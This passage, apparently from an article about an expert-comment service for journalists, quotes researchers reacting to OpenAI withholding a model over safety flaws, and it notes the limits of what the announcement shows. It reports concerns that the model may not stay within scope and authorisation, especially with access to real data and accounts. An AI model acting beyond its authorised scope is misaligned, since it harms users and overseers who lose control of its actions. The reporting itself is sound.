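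Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said the flaws could pose serious risks, especially if the model had access to real data and accounts. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by "staying in scope and authorisation", one of the areas of concern. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported withholding the model but said the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. A reporter could include that caveat in a story.

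Expert comments cannot replace the missing evidence. These experts were reacting to OpenAI's announcement, and several went beyond explaining the finding to argue for regulation or independent oversight. The service also works mainly through journalists, so it can do little about posts that spread before a reporter asks for comment.
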